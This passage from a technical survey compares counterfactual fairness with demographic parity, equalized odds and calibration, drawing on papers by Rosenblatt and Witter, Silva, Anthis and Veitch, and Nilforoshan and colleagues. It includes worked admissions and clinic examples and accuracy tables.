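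Bothmann and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they knew the true causal graph. Correcting with that graph reduced the gap between the sexes in average predicted risk from 0.112 to −0.002. When they let sex affect age as well but omitted that effect from the graph used for the correction, the gap fell only from 0.172 to 0.036, so about a fifth of it remained.

It is hard to measure how much this method reduces accuracy, because the corrected model predicts outcomes in a world where sex has no effect, and nobody has data on those outcomes. Bothmann and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that either model is better because it scores higher on its own data.

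### The case that counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

Rank matching gives women the same distribution of loan requests as men of the same age. An analyst could also match the groups' predictions directly, without drawing a causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that little separates the two criteria. Their argument has two parts:

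- A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. Its predictions depend only on background factors, which are by assumption unrelated to the protected attribute, so the predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- A predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair. Define each person's background factor as their prediction. This factor is unrelated to the protected attribute and, by definition, would not change if the attribute did.

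Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data. One simple method takes each person's rank among their own group's predictions and gives them the prediction at that rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2, and both passed a test for demographic parity. Level 3 had a lower error, 0.908, but failed the test (p < 0.001). The simple method also preserves the order of people within each group, which they regard as important for trust. Levels 2 and 3 change that order considerably.

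### Silva's reply

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when a predictor uses only background factors unrelated to the protected attribute. But counterfactual fairness also allows a predictor to use characteristics that the attribute does not affect, even if they are more common in one group.

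A counterfactually fair score can still violate demographic parity. In the clinic example, when severity is a covariate, changing a patient's group would not change their severity, so a score based only on severity (51.4% for severe cases and 15.8% for mild ones) is counterfactually fair. The average score is 37.2% in group 1 and 30.0% in group 0 because group 1 has a larger share of severe cases. Path-specific criteria have no simple connection to parity either.

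Silva shows that the reverse implication also fails, using two groups and one feature X with a normal distribution in each. Group g has mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g. The predictor measures how far a person is from their own group's average:

Ŷ = (X − μ_G) / σ_G.

These predictions have a standard normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly. Counterfactual fairness depends on what each person's X would have been in the other group. Suppose the two potential values, X(0) and X(1), are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A person whose prediction is z would then have had a prediction drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². For someone one standard deviation above their group's average, the possibilities include:

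| Correlation ρ | Average prediction in the other group | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

Only ρ = 1 makes the prediction counterfactually fair. We cannot determine ρ from any data, for the same reason that we could not distinguish the two models in the salary example. The correlation between women's performance and the performance they would have had as men was 1 in one model and −1 in the other.

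Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with demographic parity can violate counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. They avoid this in their proof by letting the analyst choose a model that suits the predictor. Silva objects that defining a quantity for mathematical convenience does not make it a cause. This objection is persuasive because a model chosen to fit the predictor cannot show a rejected applicant what would have happened if she had belonged to the other group.

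The first part of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is still useful in practice, within a limit that Kusner and colleagues had already noted in their supplement. Parity follows when the background factors are unrelated to the protected attribute and the records determine them exactly, as Level 3 assumes. So if a Level 3 predictor fails a parity test, either the causal model or its fit is wrong. A Level 2 predictor can fail even if the causal model is correct, because the analyst infers only a range of likely values for each person's background factors, and that range can depend on group. The clinic's Level 2 scores average 33.6% in both groups, but the individual scores are 45.3% and 16.0% in group 1 and 50.5% and 22.3% in group 0.

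### Parity among people with the same background

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real equivalence between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity by comparing people with the same background factor. In its example, this factor is a student's ability, V, which is unrelated to group membership. Coursework depends on ability, group and random disturbances, such as a distracting neighbor. The paper proves that a prediction of later grades is counterfactually fair exactly when it has the same distribution in each group among students of equal ability. Because ability is unrelated to group, demographic parity then also holds across all students, but overall parity does not guarantee parity at each level of ability.

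The proof requires that the records determine each student's ability. It also requires defining the counterfactual so that the student keeps the same ability but the random disturbances are drawn again. Silva's unknown correlation then doesn't affect whether the predictor counts as fair, because the criterion compares distributions of predictions and doesn't depend on what one student's coursework would have been under the same disturbances. This protects individuals less, but it is reasonable if the disturbances are luck.

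The fair predictor averages the groups' ordinary predictions at the same percentile and ability, weighted by group size. For example, suppose that among students of equal ability, the 70th-percentile predicted grade is 13 in one group and 15 in the other. If the groups are the same size, a student at that percentile in either group gets a fair prediction of 14. This method can correct an existing model without retraining it, but it requires an estimate of ability, and the paper does not address how to get one.

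These results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity | The predictor uses only background factors that are unrelated to the protected attribute and that the records determine exactly |
| Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness | Changing group would leave people's ranks unchanged, and the predictor keeps those ranks within each group |
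| Counterfactual fairness is the same as parity at each level of a background factor | The records determine the factor, the factor is unrelated to the protected attribute, and the counterfactual redraws random disturbances |

### When the criterion matches another group criterion

Depending on how the data arose, demographic parity may be the wrong thing to test. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify three situations in which counterfactual fairness matches a different observable criterion:

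- Measurement error matches demographic parity. For example, race might affect whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one.
- Selection on the outcome matches equalized odds. People who are ill, and people with higher incomes, might be more likely to have laboratory tests and so appear in the data.
- Selection on the predictors matches calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rate in each group. A bank's records, for example, might cover only people whose finances and group led them to become customers.

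In the laboratory example, illness and income are associated among the people tested, even if they are unrelated in the population, so a fair prediction of illness can differ on average between income groups. But among people who are ill, the features that income does not affect have the same distribution at every income, and the same is true among people who are not ill. A prediction based on those features therefore satisfies equalized odds.

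These matches depend on strong conditions. The protected attribute and the other variables must have no common cause. The association between the attribute and the recorded outcome must be "purely spurious", meaning that, within each group, the features affected by the attribute add no information about the outcome. No two causal effects may cancel exactly, as two did in the salary example. The clinic does not meet these conditions, because group membership affects treatment and treatment affects the outcome.

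### The cost in accuracy

Fair models are usually less accurate than unconstrained ones when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In Chikahara's 2026 simulations, fair methods had about a fifth more prediction error. But if bias has distorted the data, accuracy on those data is a poor measure of how well a model would do without the bias.

Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding each kind of bias to the Adult income data, with a simulated protected attribute. Their fair predictor takes the predictions an ordinary model would give a person as a member of each group and averages them, weighted by the groups' sizes. The table compares accuracy on the biased data and on data without the added bias.

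| Added bias | Ordinary model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Ordinary model, unbiased data | Fair model, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

With measurement error, the fair model was 5.8 points less accurate on the biased data but 1.7 points more accurate on the unbiased data. In each case, it came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching group criterion, but it could still fail the other criteria badly. With measurement error, for example, its calibration gap was 82 points.

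Anthis and Veitch prove that a fair predictor can be the most accurate one possible on unbiased data. This holds for selection on the predictors, and for selection on the outcome if the overall outcome rate stays the same. For measurement error, whether it holds depends on how the errors arise. If group membership changes people's outcomes, a fair predictor may be less accurate even with perfect data. The experiment favors the method because the researchers created the bias and knew its form.

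In the setting studied by Generali Lince and colleagues, correcting the predictions for fairness raises the mean squared error by at most the average squared distance between each group's predictions and the corrected ones, matched by rank at each level of ability. If two groups of equal size always differ by two grade points, as in the example with 13 and 15, every prediction moves by one point and the mean squared error rises by at most 1. Estimating the correction from data adds further error and leaves some unfairness. The added error and the remaining unfairness shrink in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving them takes roughly eight times as many people.

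### Fair decisions that are worse on every goal

A school or clinic also needs to consider what its decisions achieve. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that decision rules satisfying common causal fairness criteria are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another rule that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness.

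Their main example is a college that knows each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a limited share of them. The value of admitting someone is

P(graduates if admitted) + λ if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group.

Stakeholders may disagree about λ, the nonnegative weight given to diversity. For almost any distribution of applicants, a causally fair rule produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could achieve by pursuing those goals directly. Under one prominent definition, a rule is fair only if it admits every applicant with the same probability.

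A made-up example shows how this can happen with counterfactual fairness. The college has 100 places for 200 applicants. Belonging to group 1 lowers some people's test scores and raises nobody's. Of the 50 high scorers in group 0, 20 would still have scored high if they had belonged to group 1, and the other 30 would have scored low.

All 20 high scorers in group 1 would have scored high in group 0 too, so high scorers in both groups must have the same chance of admission. The chance for high scorers in group 0 must also equal the average chance they would have had in group 1, where most of them would have scored low. Low scorers in group 1 must therefore have the same chance as high scorers. Low scorers in group 0 would have scored low in group 1 as well, so they must also have that chance, and the only fair rule is a lottery that gives everyone the same chance.

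| Applicants | Number | Chance of graduating if admitted | Admitted by lottery | Admitted by another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high score | 50 | 90% | 25 | 49 |
| Group 0, low score | 50 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Group 1, high score | 20 | 90% | 10 | 20 |
| Group 1, low score | 80 | 50% | 40 | 31 |
| Expected graduates | | | 64 | 77.6 |
| Students from group 1 | | | 50 | 51 |

The other rule does better on both goals, so everyone who values graduation, diversity or both would prefer it.

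The theorem's model assumes that everyone the college admits attends, and that one student's admission doesn't affect another's chance of graduating. The result also holds only "almost always". For an exception, suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers every score by exactly 10 points, and that the chance of graduating depends only on the score and rises with it. Admitting the top half of each group is then counterfactually fair, because nobody's rank would change. Moving a place from group 0 to group 1 would increase diversity but reduce the expected number of graduates, and moving one the other way would do the opposite, so no rule does better on both goals. This differs from the lottery case because the college can work out exactly what each applicant would have scored in the other group.

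One reply is that counterfactual fairness should apply to predictions and not to final decisions. Silva makes this distinction and suggests that a college could use fair predictions alongside other aims, such as admitting a minimum number of students from a particular background. This avoids the lottery, but the college's decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair. Silva also accepts that a fair prediction does not remove the difficulties a disadvantaged student will face after admission, and proposes sharing the burden of failure, for example by making it easier to transfer to another program.

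Another reply draws on Anthis and Veitch's finding about biased data. If a college's records of success are biased, a rule that seems to produce fewer successes may not actually do so. This reply does not address the theorem, which concerns students' true chances of graduating.

A defender of the criterion could also reject the assumption that only graduation and diversity matter. In the constructed case, the other rule admits 39% of low scorers from group 1 and none from group 0. A rejected low scorer from group 0 could complain that they would have had a chance of admission in group 1, and the lottery is the only rule under which nobody has such a complaint. But the lottery reduces the expected number of graduates in both groups, from 44.1 to 35 in group 0 and from 33.5 to 29 in group 1.
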